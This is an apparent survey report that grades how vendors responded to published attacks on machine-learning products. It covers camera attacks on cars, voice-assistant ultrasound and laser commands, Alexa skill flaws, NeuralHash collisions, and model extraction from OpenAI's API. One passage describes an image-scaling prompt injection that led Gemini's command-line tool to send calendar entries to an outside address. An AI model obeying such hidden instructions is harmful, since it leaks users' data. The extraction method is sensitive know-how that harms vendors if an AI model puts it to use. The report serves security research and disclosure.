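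The danger on the road was small, as McAfee itself said. The driver had to engage cruise control at the right moment and then ignore a car that was speeding up. A map of known speed limits would catch the error without a better camera, and Beene reports that manufacturers were adding such maps. This would count as a class-level fix for false speed limits, but carmakers have reason to want maps even if nobody tampers with signs, since signs can be dirty, missing or hidden behind a truck.

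### Lane markings

Tesla's response to another report shows that the company could act quickly on some flaws. *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), from Keen Security Lab at the Chinese technology company Tencent, described three attacks on a Model S. In one, the researchers used a conventional break-in to take over the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and then steered the car with a wireless gamepad. The other two deceived the car's cameras and required no break-in.

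One of these attacks used an image to turn on a Tesla's wipers in dry weather. Most cars with automatic wipers detect rain with an optical sensor, but Tesla used a fisheye camera and a neural network that estimated the probability that the windscreen was wet. The image was designed to raise that estimate. The other attack used a few stickers on the road. Autopilot misidentified them as a lane marking and steered the car into the oncoming lane.

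Tencent Keen Security Lab published Tesla's reply to each attack. Tesla said that security updates in 2017 and 2018 had fixed the main flaw behind the steering attack before the lab reported this research. The lab says that Tesla had also fixed the problem behind an earlier break-in immediately after hearing about it. Tesla objected that the wiper attack used a television screen placed directly in front of the windscreen, which no driver would encounter, and that the wiper feature was still in beta. It said that the stickers used in the lane attack were "not a real-world concern" because a driver can always override Autopilot with the steering wheel or the brakes, and should be prepared to.

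So Tesla patched the software flaw but did not fix either camera attack, even though the same team had found all three. The team was also on good terms with Tesla. Tencent owned shares in the company, and the South China Morning Post reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had publicly acknowledged the work. Tesla praised the researchers' skill but ruled that the report did not qualify for a bug bounty, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*. The grade for the camera attacks is "acknowledged only", which is slightly generous because Tesla accepted that the car behaved as described but denied that this was a problem.

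Tesla's objection to the wiper attack is convincing. Its answer on lanes depends on whether a driver can react in time, which Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) set out to test in *Dirty Road Can Attack*. They looked for an attack that would push a car out of its lane in less than 2.5 seconds, which they took as the average time a driver needs to react to a hazard. They also wanted the attack to work on roads with proper lane lines, because the Tencent stickers had worked on a road without any.

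The attack targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in more than 80 car models. A neural network finds the lane lines in the camera image, a controller calculates the steering angle that would keep the car between them, and the car turns its wheels towards that angle. In the cars studied, the steering angle can change by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. Fooling the network in a single video frame is therefore almost useless, because it moves a car travelling at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres.

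The attack has to keep working frame after frame, and each success moves the car, which changes what the camera sees next. Sato and colleagues accounted for this by simulating the car's motion while they designed the attack. They disguised it as a road repair, using a large patch with grey, dirt-like stains and the real lane lines still visible on top. In 80 scenarios from recorded drives, the patch made the car leave its lane at least 97.5% of the time, in an average of 0.9 seconds or less.

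The researchers never laid the patch in front of a moving car. In a test with a real Toyota Camry, they fed the false lane positions directly into OpenPilot. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten runs, and its automatic emergency brake never engaged. This is good evidence that the other safety features would not prevent a crash if the lane detector failed, but weaker evidence that a printed patch would make the detector fail. An attacker would also have to carry a lot of material, since one version of the patch used eight pieces, each 1.8 by 7.2 metres.

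In August 2020, the researchers began contacting 13 companies that were developing lane-centring systems, according to the project's website, also titled *Dirty Road Can Attack*. Ten replied that they had started investigations, and some met with the team. A year later, UC Irvine's *Computer Science Team Presents Research* repeated these figures and added that the researchers had started designing their own defence. Neither account mentions a fix by any of the 13 companies.

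On that record, ten companies get the grade "acknowledged only" and three get "no response". The researchers did not say which company gave which answer, so nobody else can check the replies against current products. One of the ten may have fixed its product without announcing it, but a good fix was not readily available. The defences the researchers tried on the neural network either failed or made ordinary lane-keeping worse, and a laser sensor to double-check the camera would have cost about $4,000 or more per car.

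### Projected images

An attacker can also fool a car's camera with images of objects that aren't there. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, a project at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected a picture of a person onto the road at night, and a Tesla Model X braked for it. They projected a road sign with a false speed limit, and a Mobileye 630, a driver-warning device, reported that limit to the driver. They also inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard. The stop sign reliably fooled the Tesla when shown for 0.42 seconds and the Mobileye device when shown for 0.125 seconds.

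These attacks require no knowledge of the model and almost no machine learning, because the projected image already looks like a person. The researchers write that these projections, which they call phantoms, are "definitely not bugs". They blame a general weakness of detectors that haven't been trained to distinguish real objects from pictures of them.

Mobileye gave a similar answer. The researchers wrote to Mobileye and Tesla between May and October 2019, and Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images* gives the replies as the researchers reported them. Mobileye said there was "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw", since the system had seen an image of a sign and recognised it. Tesla declined to comment because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign feature in their car. The researchers replied that this feature had played no part when the car braked for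 a phantom or steered into the oncoming lane.

Tesla later removed the experimental code from its software, according to the researchers. It gave no reason for the removal, which didn't address the attacks that had worked without the feature.

The phantom study retested its attack on newer hardware, which is rare in this field. In 2020 the team repeated the attack on HW3, the next generation of Tesla's Autopilot computer, and the car again stopped for a phantom. WIRED covered this in an article that Ben-Gurion University republished as *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*. Tesla told the researchers by email that Autopilot was only for "a fully attentive driver" who was ready to take over at any time. Mirsky replied that people don't use it that way. Both vendors are graded "acknowledged only", and the retest shows that Tesla's newer hardware had not removed the weakness.

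Nassi and colleagues proposed a fix called GhostBusters, which uses four small neural networks to examine a detected object's light, surface, depth and surroundings, then combines their results. In their tests, it caught 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms. But Nassi conceded to WIRED that a car that ignores anything its other sensors can't confirm will sometimes ignore a real obstacle. Tesla had apparently decided that braking for a picture was the safer mistake. That is a reasonable choice for a camera-based car, though an attacker can exploit it.

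Cars with laser sensors (lidar) avoid most of this dilemma. Charlie Miller, a security engineer at the self-driving company Cruise, told WIRED that lidar measures distance and would not respond to a picture on a billboard. Cruise adopted lidar for reasons other than phantom attacks, so this resistance is a side effect.

### Commercial sign recognition in 2023 and 2024 cars

Most of these studies tested one or two car models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published attacks could hide a sign from four models sold to consumers, all from model years 2023 or 2024. They presented their paper, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

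Wang and colleagues chose the three published attacks that had fooled unfamiliar models in physical tests. One was the stop-sign sticker team's 2018 attack on detectors. None of the three teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. They developed each attack on two public detectors, a fast single-stage one (YOLOv5) and a slower two-stage one (Faster R-CNN), and used the results as transfer attacks on the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. With three attacks and two detectors for each of these five pairs of car and sign, there were 30 combinations.

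The team put the signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove past each one three times at 5 mph. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two worked in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that recognised both kinds of sign. That is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported when they moved their attacks from one research model to another. One of the three attacks had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper, but it failed on all four cars in this test.

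The two percentages differ partly because the studies defined success differently. The original papers counted individual video frames in which the detector missed the sign. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to show the sign to the driver when it mattered, which is a stricter and more useful test.

The stricter test also showed that three of the four cars stored a detected sign until they had passed its position, however long that took. The researchers showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Those three cars still displayed the sign correctly. Ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds.

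This memory affects the two kinds of attack in opposite ways. To hide a sign, the attacker has to fool the detector at every moment when the car might register it, because one correct detection is enough. To make a false sign appear, the attacker has to succeed only once. Suppose that the car has *m* separate chances to register a sign and that the attack works with probability *x* at each of them. Then:

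- the chance of hiding a real sign is *x*^*m*
- the chance of making a false sign appear is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*m*

For an attack that works half the time at each chance, the results are as follows.

| Chances to register the sign | Hiding attack succeeds | False-sign attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 96.9% |

The number of chances is *d*/(*vt*), where *d* is the distance at which the detector can first read the sign, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the time the car needs to store a detection. A car travelling at 30 mph covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds, so if it needs half a second to store a sign, it has four or five chances. The full formula in the paper also lets the attack's success rate vary with distance, which matters because stickers often work better from far away than from close up.

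Wang and colleagues applied the formula to the three attacks, this time on research models that the attacker knew completely. The 2018 sticker attack's score dropped from 56.8% under the usual measure to 6.6% under the formula, and another attack's score dropped from 47.5% to 5.2%. The third attack's score dropped less, from 87.1% to 45.1%. A false-sign attack from the same paper as the third scored 87.6% under the formula, although it had looked weaker than the hiding attack under the usual measure.

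The formula assumes the chances are independent, but they probably aren't, because the same stickers face the same camera in the same light throughout the approach. On the real cars, each attack also worked in every run or in none. If one failure makes others more likely, hiding attacks succeed more often than the formula predicts, and false-sign attacks succeed less often.

Memory also explains the road results less well than the mathematics suggests. The one car without memory was never fooled, while the car that twice missed the stop sign had it. Something else must have protected the first car, perhaps a detector that differed enough from the two public ones. The researchers call memory one potential major factor, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. They also didn't test false-sign attacks on the four cars. The closest evidence that such attacks are the greater danger comes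 from the phantom experiments, in which a sign shown on a billboard for less than half a second fooled a Tesla.

Carmakers probably did not introduce the memory as a defence. A new speed limit applies only once the car has passed the sign, and the cars displayed it at that point, so they had to store it until then. If the memory does protect the cars from hiding attacks, this is a side effect of displaying the limit at the right time.

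Wang and colleagues tested one car model from each of four manufacturers, told all four about the results and agreed to keep the models anonymous. They chose the four from five candidates, made by Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai. They report no fix, so the grade is at most "acknowledged only". They estimate that the results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car the five brands sold, not just the four models tested. Still, this evidence is much broader than that of earlier studies. It suggests that many published hiding attacks gave carmakers little to fix, although two of the attacks defeated one popular car's stop-sign detection every time.

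### Face recognition in the cloud

Online image services are easier to change than cars, because the vendor can replace a model on its own servers overnight.

Hosseini and colleagues at the University of Washington showed in 2017 that random specks of noise could make Google's Cloud Vision service mislabel pictures that people still recognised easily. They reported that filtering out the noise before classification mostly restored the right labels. Such a filter is easy to add, but a customer who sees better labels can't tell whether Google added one or trained a stronger model.

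Fawkes, a free program from Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago, raised the same difficulty in 2020. It makes small changes to people's photographs before they post them online. If a company trains a face-recognition system on these photographs, the system learns a distorted version of each face and fails to recognise the person in an unaltered picture. This is a poisoning attack, but the attackers are people protecting their privacy. The team reported that it worked every time against services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Megvii.

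In early 2021 the Fawkes team reported that Microsoft's service had become resistant to the attack, and they released a stronger version that spring. They suspected that Microsoft had trained its model on altered photographs. If so, this was at least a narrow fix, and one of the fastest responses to academic work on images. However, the evidence is the team's own retest, in which the attack failed, and an ordinary model upgrade could have had the same effect.

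Radiya-Dixit and colleagues explained in 2021 why this might happen without any effort by the vendor. The protection on a posted photograph can't be updated, so a company can keep the photograph and wait for a better model. They showed that newer face-recognition models could defeat older protections even without being trained to. In 2022 Microsoft restricted who could use its face-recognition service, but it presented the decision as part of its responsible AI policy, and the decision did not concern altered photographs.

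### Apple's photo-scanning plan

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before a user's phone uploaded them to its iCloud storage. The check relied on NeuralHash, a neural network that turns a picture into a short code. It is supposed to give similar pictures the same code, so that a resized copy still matches, and give different pictures different codes. Apple planned to have staff review an account after about 30 matches.

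About two weeks later, a programmer extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's existing software and published it. Within a day or so, others had made a collision, a pair of quite different pictures with the same code. In principle, an attacker could use collisions to send someone harmless-looking pictures that trigger a false alarm. Struppek and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt later showed in more detail how to create collisions, and also how to change a picture slightly so that its code no longer matched.

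Apple replied that the published version was not final, and that a second, secret check on its servers would catch false matches before any person saw them. The second check was a serious answer to the collisions, because an attacker can't easily design a picture to fool a model they can't query. It did not help with evasion, because a picture that doesn't match on the phone never reaches the server check.

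Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, mainly for reasons other than the collisions. Privacy groups and security researchers had begun protesting as soon as Apple announced the plan, before anyone had published a collision. Their chief objection was that governments could force Apple to search for other material, which would be true even if NeuralHash worked perfectly. In 2023, Apple explained its decision by citing new ways for thieves to steal data and a slippery slope towards wider surveillance. The collisions gave critics a vivid example and may have made the postponement easier to justify, but they were at most a small part of the reason for it. Apple never launched the scanning, so no deployed product changed.

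### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

The image-scaling attack, which Xiao and colleagues published in 2019, has gone the longest without a general fix, although the remedy has been public for years. Many common methods of shrinking a large picture use only a small share of its pixels, so an attacker who knows which pixels are used can set them to control what picture the model receives.

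In 2020, Quiring and colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig traced the attack to the scaling method rather than the model. A method that averages over all the pixels leaves the attacker very little room to manipulate the result, and some popular software libraries already offered one. Developers could therefore block this whole class of attack by changing a setting, with slightly more computation. Few other attacks on machine learning can be blocked as a class.

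Five years later the attack still worked on new products. In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits used image scaling for prompt injection, hiding text in pictures that became readable only after an AI assistant shrank them. The firm demonstrated this on several Google products, including Gemini's command-line tool, where a picture caused the assistant to send calendar entries to an outside address. Google replied that the command-line demonstration depended on a non-default setting that let the assistant act without asking the user first.

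Google's point limits the damage without removing the cause, so the grade is "acknowledged only". Trail of Bits recommended that products either avoid shrinking pictures or show users the exact image the model receives. The 2019 attack had fooled classifiers, and the engineers who built assistants six years later may have had no reason to read about it. By then a hidden picture could do more than produce a wrong label, because the system that read it could also send messages and open files.

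## Did attacks on voice assistants get fixed?

Vendors have fixed few of them, judging by their public statements. An attack on a voice assistant can exploit the microphone, the model that turns speech into text, or the rules about which commands and apps the assistant accepts. Apple, Amazon and Google gave noncommittal replies or none to two attacks on microphones, and a variant of one still worked six years after the first reports. Vendors responded even less to attacks on the speech model, though some of these attacks stopped working on Siri. The clearest fix was to a rule. In January 2021, university researchers reported a flaw that let Alexa apps stay open through long silences, and Amazon said in March 2022 that it had fixed it.

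### Ultrasound and laser light

People can't hear sounds above about 20 kHz, and phones and smart speakers filter them out before trying to recognise speech. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, got voice commands past this filter. The team, from Zhejiang University in China, played an ultrasonic tone and varied its strength in the pattern of a spoken command. The attack works because a microphone's output isn't exactly proportional to the sound that reaches it. It also contains a small part proportional to the square of that sound:

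output = *A* × input + *B* × input²

If *m*(*t*) is the spoken command and *f* is the frequency of the tone, the input is (1 + *m*(*t*)) × cos(2π*ft*). Squaring a cosine gives a constant plus a cosine at twice the frequency. The squared part of the output therefore splits into ultrasound at around 2*f*, which the filter removes, and a low-frequency remainder:

*B* × (½ + *m*(*t*) + ½*m*(*t*)²)

The middle term is the spoken command at its normal pitch. The microphone recreates the command before the signal reaches the filter, so the filter lets it through like any other speech.

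*Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) used a laser instead of sound. The microphones in phones and smart speakers also produce a signal when light strikes them. A laser whose brightness follows the sound wave of a command therefore has the same effect as speaking the command, and it works even through a closed window.

Zhang and colleagues tested ultrasonic commands on 16 devices. On a website also called *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues list 17 devices that obeyed commands sent by laser. For each device, the table gives the greatest distance at which an ultrasonic command worked after someone activated the assistant by hand, and the lowest laser power that worked from 30 cm away. An ordinary laser pointer emits up to 5 milliwatts (mW).

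| Brand | Ultrasound: greatest distance | Laser: lowest power |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone 4s 175 cm, Watch 111 cm, iPad mini 4 92 cm, MacBook 31 cm, iPhone SE 30 cm, iPhone 7 Plus 18 cm, iPhone 5s 7.5 cm, iPhone 6s 4 cm, iPhone 6 Plus never | iPhone XR 21 mW, iPad 27 mW |
| Amazon | Echo 165 cm | Echo Plus 2.4 and 2.9 mW (two generations), Echo Dot 7 and 9 mW (two generations), Fire TV Cube 13 mW, Echo Show 5 17 mW, Echo 25 mW, Echo Spot 29 mW |
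| Google | Nexus 7 88 cm, Nexus 5X 6 cm | Home 0.5 mW, Nest Cam IQ 9 mW, Home Mini 16 mW, Pixel 2 46 mW |
| Others | ThinkPad T440p 58 cm, Galaxy S6 edge 36 cm, Huawei Honor 7 13 cm, Audi Q3 10 cm | Ecobee 4 1.7 mW, Facebook Portal Mini 18 mW, Galaxy S9 60 mW |

The ultrasound distances were measured on a laboratory bench with a professional signal generator. A portable version, made from a phone and less than $3 of added parts, had a range of 27 cm. An Apple Watch carried out "turn on airplane mode" every time with office noise in the background, but only 30% of the time with street noise. A separate study, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), reported better results, with 100% success against an Android phone from 3 metres and 80% against an Echo from 2 metres.

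The laser attack works from much further away. With a 5 mW laser, Sugawara and colleagues controlled a Google Home and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 metres, the length of the longest corridor they had. The equipment cost less than $600, but an attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone and has to aim carefully.

Recognizing the owner's voice gave limited protection against either attack. Siri checked whether "Hey Siri" came from its owner but did not check who spoke the command that followed. When Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice, 35 of 89 other synthetic voices could wake it. In 2019, smart speakers had such checks turned off by default.

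### What the vendors said about their microphones

Google and Amazon told reporters in 2017 that they were reviewing the ultrasound findings (Tannam, *Voice assistants fooled by ‘dolphin’ ultrasound messages, according to new research*). Apple declined to comment (Sophos, 2017). The security researcher Steven Murdoch expected vendors to make their speakers ignore high frequencies. The designer Gadi Amit warned that this might make the assistants worse at understanding speech.

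Apple already sold a phone that mostly resisted the attack. The iPhone 6 Plus never carried out an ultrasonic command, though Zhang and colleagues could wake it from 2 cm away. But the iPhone 7 Plus, released two years later, carried out commands from 18 cm. Apple probably hadn't chosen the older phone's microphone for its resistance to ultrasound, or it would have kept that property.

Software might also have helped, because the squared term in the formula leaves distortion that ordinary speech lacks. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ten of 24 recordings of "Hey Siri", and it correctly sorted the other 14 as spoken or ultrasonic. The test was tiny, but it shows that vendors had a defense to try that didn't require replacing microphones.

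Before publishing the laser attack, the researchers told Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Tesla, Ford and the smart-lock maker August about it, and agreed on a publication date of 4 November 2019. They also told Analog Devices, a major microphone supplier that had helped fund the research. FOX 35 Orlando's *Amazon Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Assistant can be hacked using lasers* quotes Amazon and Google as again saying they were reviewing the research. Apple declined to comment to CNN, whose report KSL NewsRadio ran as *Researchers used a laser to hack Alexa and other voice assistants* (2019). In that report, the researchers said that only a redesigned microphone, such as one with an obstacle in the light's path, would truly fix the problem.

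Cheaper partial defences were available. A single laser hits only one microphone, so a speaker with several microphones could reject a command that only one picks up. An assistant could also ask a random question before unlocking a door. Amazon already let customers set a spoken PIN for purchases and locks, but Sugawara and colleagues found that some systems let an attacker keep guessing the PIN.

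Google and Amazon get "acknowledged only" for both attacks, which is generous because in these statements neither company confirmed the flaw. Apple did not respond publicly to either attack, although its security team stayed in contact with the laser researchers. Those researchers knew of no malicious use, which makes the companies' lack of urgency easier to understand.

### Newer devices and near-ultrasound

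Six years after DolphinAttack, *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)* (Xia, Chen and Xu, 2023) showed that an attacker could exploit the same microphone flaw without a special speaker. NUIT uses frequencies from 16 kHz up, which most adults can't hear but ordinary phones and televisions can play. The attacker can put the signal in an online video or a Zoom call, and the victim's own speaker then plays the command.

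Only 6 kHz of bandwidth is available between the limit of most people's hearing and the limit of ordinary speakers. In their slides, Xia, Chen and Xu explain that a recognisable command needs about 6 kHz, and that DolphinAttack's method sends two mirror-image copies of it, one on each side of the tone, which together take up 12 kHz. NUIT fits the command into the available band by sending just one copy.

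The project's website, *NUIT*, shows attacks on Siri, Google Assistant, Alexa and Microsoft's Cortana. One target is an iPhone 13 mini, a phone from 2021, so the flaw had outlasted several generations of hardware. NUIT is not an exact retest of DolphinAttack, because a vendor could have blocked everything above 20 kHz, as Murdoch expected, and still let most of NUIT's signal through. NUIT shows that vendors had not removed the underlying flaw, but they may have made the original attack harder.

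Most victims would have noticed at least part of the attack. When a phone's own speaker plays the attacker's command, the assistant's spoken reply can alert the owner. Only Siri could be made to obey without an audible reply, because the attacker could first tell it to lower its volume to 6%. The Debrief's *Ultrasonic Acoustic Attack* reports that fully silent attacks of this kind worked only on the iPhone X, XR and 8. Siri was also the hardest assistant to command without a sample of the owner's voice. Hale's *This devious cyberattack can target all your smart speakers without you realizing* reports that devices with Siri were the most secure of the 17 that the team tested, because they checked who was speaking.

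These tests don't cover devices that went on sale in 2025 or 2026. A newer phone with the same kind of microphone could still be vulnerable, depending on its filters and whether its software checks for the distortion.

### Commands hidden in noise and songs

Other attacks use sounds that people can hear but don't recognise as commands. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini and colleagues distorted spoken commands until listeners could no longer understand them, but Google Now, the assistant on Android phones at the time, still recognised them. Google soon replaced Google Now with Google Assistant, so the original product could no longer be retested.

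Speech recognisers first reduce a sound to a limited set of measurements, such as the strength of each frequency, and very different sounds can produce nearly the same set. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) describes attacks that exploit this step without any knowledge of the model that follows. A vendor that replaces the model may still have the weakness if the measurements stay the same.

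*CommanderSong* (2018) hid commands in music by altering songs until Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser whose internals the researchers could see, transcribed them as commands. The same songs also worked against the speech service of the Chinese company iFLYTEK. In *Devil's Whisper* (2020), Chen, Yuan and colleagues tested such songs on Google Assistant, Google Home, Cortana and an Amazon Echo. They played eight commands ten times each, and none of the attempts succeeded. *CommanderSong* therefore gave Google, Microsoft and Amazon little to fix.

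*Devil's Whisper* extended this line of research to a black-box attack. Chen and colleagues sent about 1,500 recordings to a vendor's public speech-to-text service and trained a small model to imitate the results. They then altered a song, alternating between this small model and a more advanced open-source one. The small model guided the song towards changes that would work on the vendor's system, and the open-source model made up for the small model's crudeness.

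The combined method produced working songs for 39 of 40 commands on the four assistants, compared with 10 of 40 with the open-source model alone. A song had to trigger its command only twice in 30 plays to count as working, but most did much better. In a listening test, nobody could identify a command after hearing a song once.

Chen and colleagues contacted the vendors and were still waiting for replies when they wrote the paper, so the grade for Google, Microsoft and Amazon at that point is "no response". Apple offered no public speech-to-text service to imitate, so the team tried songs made for other assistants on Siri. Seven of them worked in January 2019, but they had stopped working by July 2019. Either a routine update or a deliberate block could explain the change, as with Microsoft's resistance to Fawkes, so Apple's grade is at most "narrow fix".

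A retest suggests that Amazon had not fixed the problem. In *Alexa versus Alexa*, Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) ran the published *Devil's Whisper* software against a third-generation Echo Dot, a newer device than the original target. With the software's default settings, only 3% of the songs woke the device. After the team raised the added noise from 5,000 to 5,500 on the software's scale, 83.5% did. An attacker therefore needed only a small adjustment to wake the device, though waking an Echo is easier than making it carry out a whole command.

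### Lookalike apps and a speaker that obeys itself

Rules outside the model determine which apps a voice assistant opens and whose spoken commands it follows. Alexa's apps, called skills, need no installation and open when a user says their names. In 2018, Kumar and colleagues showed that an attacker could give a skill a name that Alexa tended to confuse with another skill's, an attack known as skill squatting. The following year, another team described malicious skills that appear to close or hand over to another skill but keep listening.

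Amazon reviews skills before it lists them. But Esposito and colleagues point out that the code runs on the developer's own server, so a developer could pass the review with a harmless skill and change it afterwards. They also cite a 2021 study by Lentzsch and colleagues of more than 90,000 skills, which found no systematic squatting but found that several skills could have the same name. So three years after the squatting paper, Amazon had not fixed the whole class of attacks, although it had little reason to because criminals made little use of them.

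Esposito and colleagues, from Royal Holloway in London and the University of Catania in Italy, found a simpler way to take over an Echo, which is to have it play a recording of a command. The Echo obeyed its own loudspeaker. An attacker could supply the recording through a malicious radio skill, or pair a phone with the Echo by Bluetooth, which took about 25 seconds and required no PIN. (The idea was not new to engineers. A patent application from 2013 describes how a device could detect a wake word that it had produced itself.)

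Two more flaws made the attack practical:

- An Echo normally turns down its own sound when it recognises the wake word, which cuts off a long command. If the attacker first played "Echo, turn off" over Bluetooth, it stopped turning the sound down.
- Amazon's rules limited silence in a skill's reply to ten seconds, but its software didn't enforce the limit. A skill could string together more than 400 ten-second pauses and stay open for over an hour, receiving whatever the user said.

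The first of these helped the team switch lights off in 14 of 15 attempts, make phone calls in 11 of 15 and buy something on Amazon in all five attempts. In three households, a skill that impersonated Alexa captured all 41 commands that people spoke to it. Anyone in the room could hear the recordings, so an attacker would do best to wait until the owners were out or asleep.

The researchers reported all three flaws to Amazon on 21 January 2021. Amazon asked for details, held a call with them in February and rated the flaws as medium severity. In November all three were still open, and Amazon was aiming to fix them in December.

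Reports disagree about what Amazon did next. Threatpost wrote that the company had patched the flaw that let an Echo command itself. But in a statement that Threatpost added to the article in March 2022, Amazon said only that it had fixed the problem with long silences "as demonstrated by the researchers", and that it monitors live skills and blocks or deactivates malicious ones. It didn't mention Bluetooth or the volume flaw. HotHardware's *Hey Alexa Go Hack Yourself* also reported a patch, but said that an attacker close enough to pair by Bluetooth could still take control. *Alexa vs. Alexa*, a student post on a University of Calgary blog, says that Amazon made the Echo resist commands from radio streams. That would be a larger change, but Amazon's statement doesn't confirm it.

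The long silences get the grade "narrow fix", and the link to the research is strong because Amazon credited the researchers. Amazon's monitoring of live skills could be more than a narrow fix, since it covers changes made after the review, but Amazon did not say it had introduced the monitoring because of this or any other paper. The Bluetooth route gets the grade "acknowledged only". The public vulnerability record for the attack, INCIBE's *CVE-2022-25809* (2022), scores it 9.8 out of 10, or "critical", far above Amazon's own rating.

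This case partly supports the idea that companies fix software and rules but leave microphones and models alone. But Bluetooth pairing without a PIN and skills with identical names are also matters of software and rules, and Amazon changed them slowly or not at all. Unlike these, the long silences broke a limit Amazon had already published, so enforcing it took nothing away from honest developers. A Bluetooth PIN would have inconvenienced customers, and eight of the 18 Echo owners the researchers surveyed used their Echo as a Bluetooth speaker.

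### Language-model assistants

Amazon and Google have since begun to replace their older assistants with ones built on language models. This does not change how a microphone responds to ultrasound or a laser, because the false command becomes an ordinary electrical signal before any model processes it. Many of the speakers are also the same, since Amazon's new assistant runs on Echo devices that customers already owned. A better model might refuse an odd request or ask for confirmation, but an everyday command such as "turn off the lights" would not call for either.

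The songs from *Devil's Whisper* would probably fail today, as they did on Siri within months, because the researchers tuned them to particular speech models. An attacker would have to make new songs, and success against 2019 models is weak evidence of how hard that would be now. Skill squatting may matter less if an assistant chooses an app by the meaning of the request instead of the sound of the app's name. But an assistant that also reads email and web pages is open to prompt injection, which doesn't require sound.

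## Which attacks on language-model services did vendors close?

Companies that sell access to language models closed more of the attacks reported to them than carmakers or makers of voice assistants did. The attacks they closed between 2023 and 2026 leaked information, such as part of a model, text from its training data or the subject of another customer's conversation. Most of the fixes were small changes to what the service sends or accepts, which vendors could make on their own servers. The fixes did not stop models from memorising training data, and in 2025 researchers could still extract nearly whole books. Jailbreaks and prompt injection, which change what a model does, have been much harder to stop.

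### How a model's answers reveal its width

A language model picks each piece of its answer from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000. The model first condenses the text so far into a much shorter list of numbers, called the hidden state. Its last layer then turns the hidden state into one score per token by multiplying it by a matrix **W**:

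scores = **W** × hidden state

The length of the hidden state is the model's width. Companies often keep the width secret because it is a good clue to the size of the whole model.

**W** has one row for each token and one column for each number in the hidden state, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same columns, whatever the prompt. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 2,048 produces lists of 100,000 scores that can vary in only 2,048 independent ways. Once an attacker has collected enough lists, each new one is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of independent lists at that point, called the rank, is the width.

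A toy model with a width of two computes scores for four tokens from two hidden numbers. The score for "cat" is the first number and the score for "dog" is the second. The score for "fish" is their sum, and the score for "bird" is twice the first minus the second.

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | cat | dog | fish | bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
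| C | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the scores. The scores for prompts A and B are independent, since neither list is a multiple of the other, but the scores for C are twice those for A plus those for B. The scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of those for A and B, so the rank stays at two. This tells the attacker that the width is two, without seeing a hidden state.

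Real scores contain rounding errors, so a new list never matches a combination of earlier ones exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the independent directions in the data and measures how much the scores vary along each. The number of directions before the variation drops sharply gives the model's width. In tests on six open models, the result was within one of the true width for five. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because the model in practice used only 757 directions.

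The same calculation recovers **W** itself, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. For example, doubling every hidden number in the toy model and halving every entry of **W** would leave the scores the same, so an attacker could not distinguish the two versions with any number of queries.

### What the attack cost

The team knew of no vendor that gave customers the full list of scores. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias setting let customers add a number to the scores of up to 300 tokens to make the model use them more or less often.

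An attacker could combine the two by adding a large bias to four tokens, which pushed them into the visible top five alongside the token that would normally have come first. The attacker then subtracted the bias to find how far each one's original score was from that token's score, and moved on to the next four. Reading all 100,000 scores for one prompt took 25,000 queries. Finding only the width took fewer queries per prompt, because the attacker needed scores for slightly more tokens than the width, not for the whole vocabulary.

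Carlini and colleagues tried this on five OpenAI models, and OpenAI confirmed that every width they found was correct.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

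The team recovered the last layers of ada and babbage and deleted the data afterwards. To protect the other three models' weights, it did not recover their last layers. OpenAI agreed to let the team publish the widths of the first three models because it was retiring them, but asked it to withhold the other two widths.

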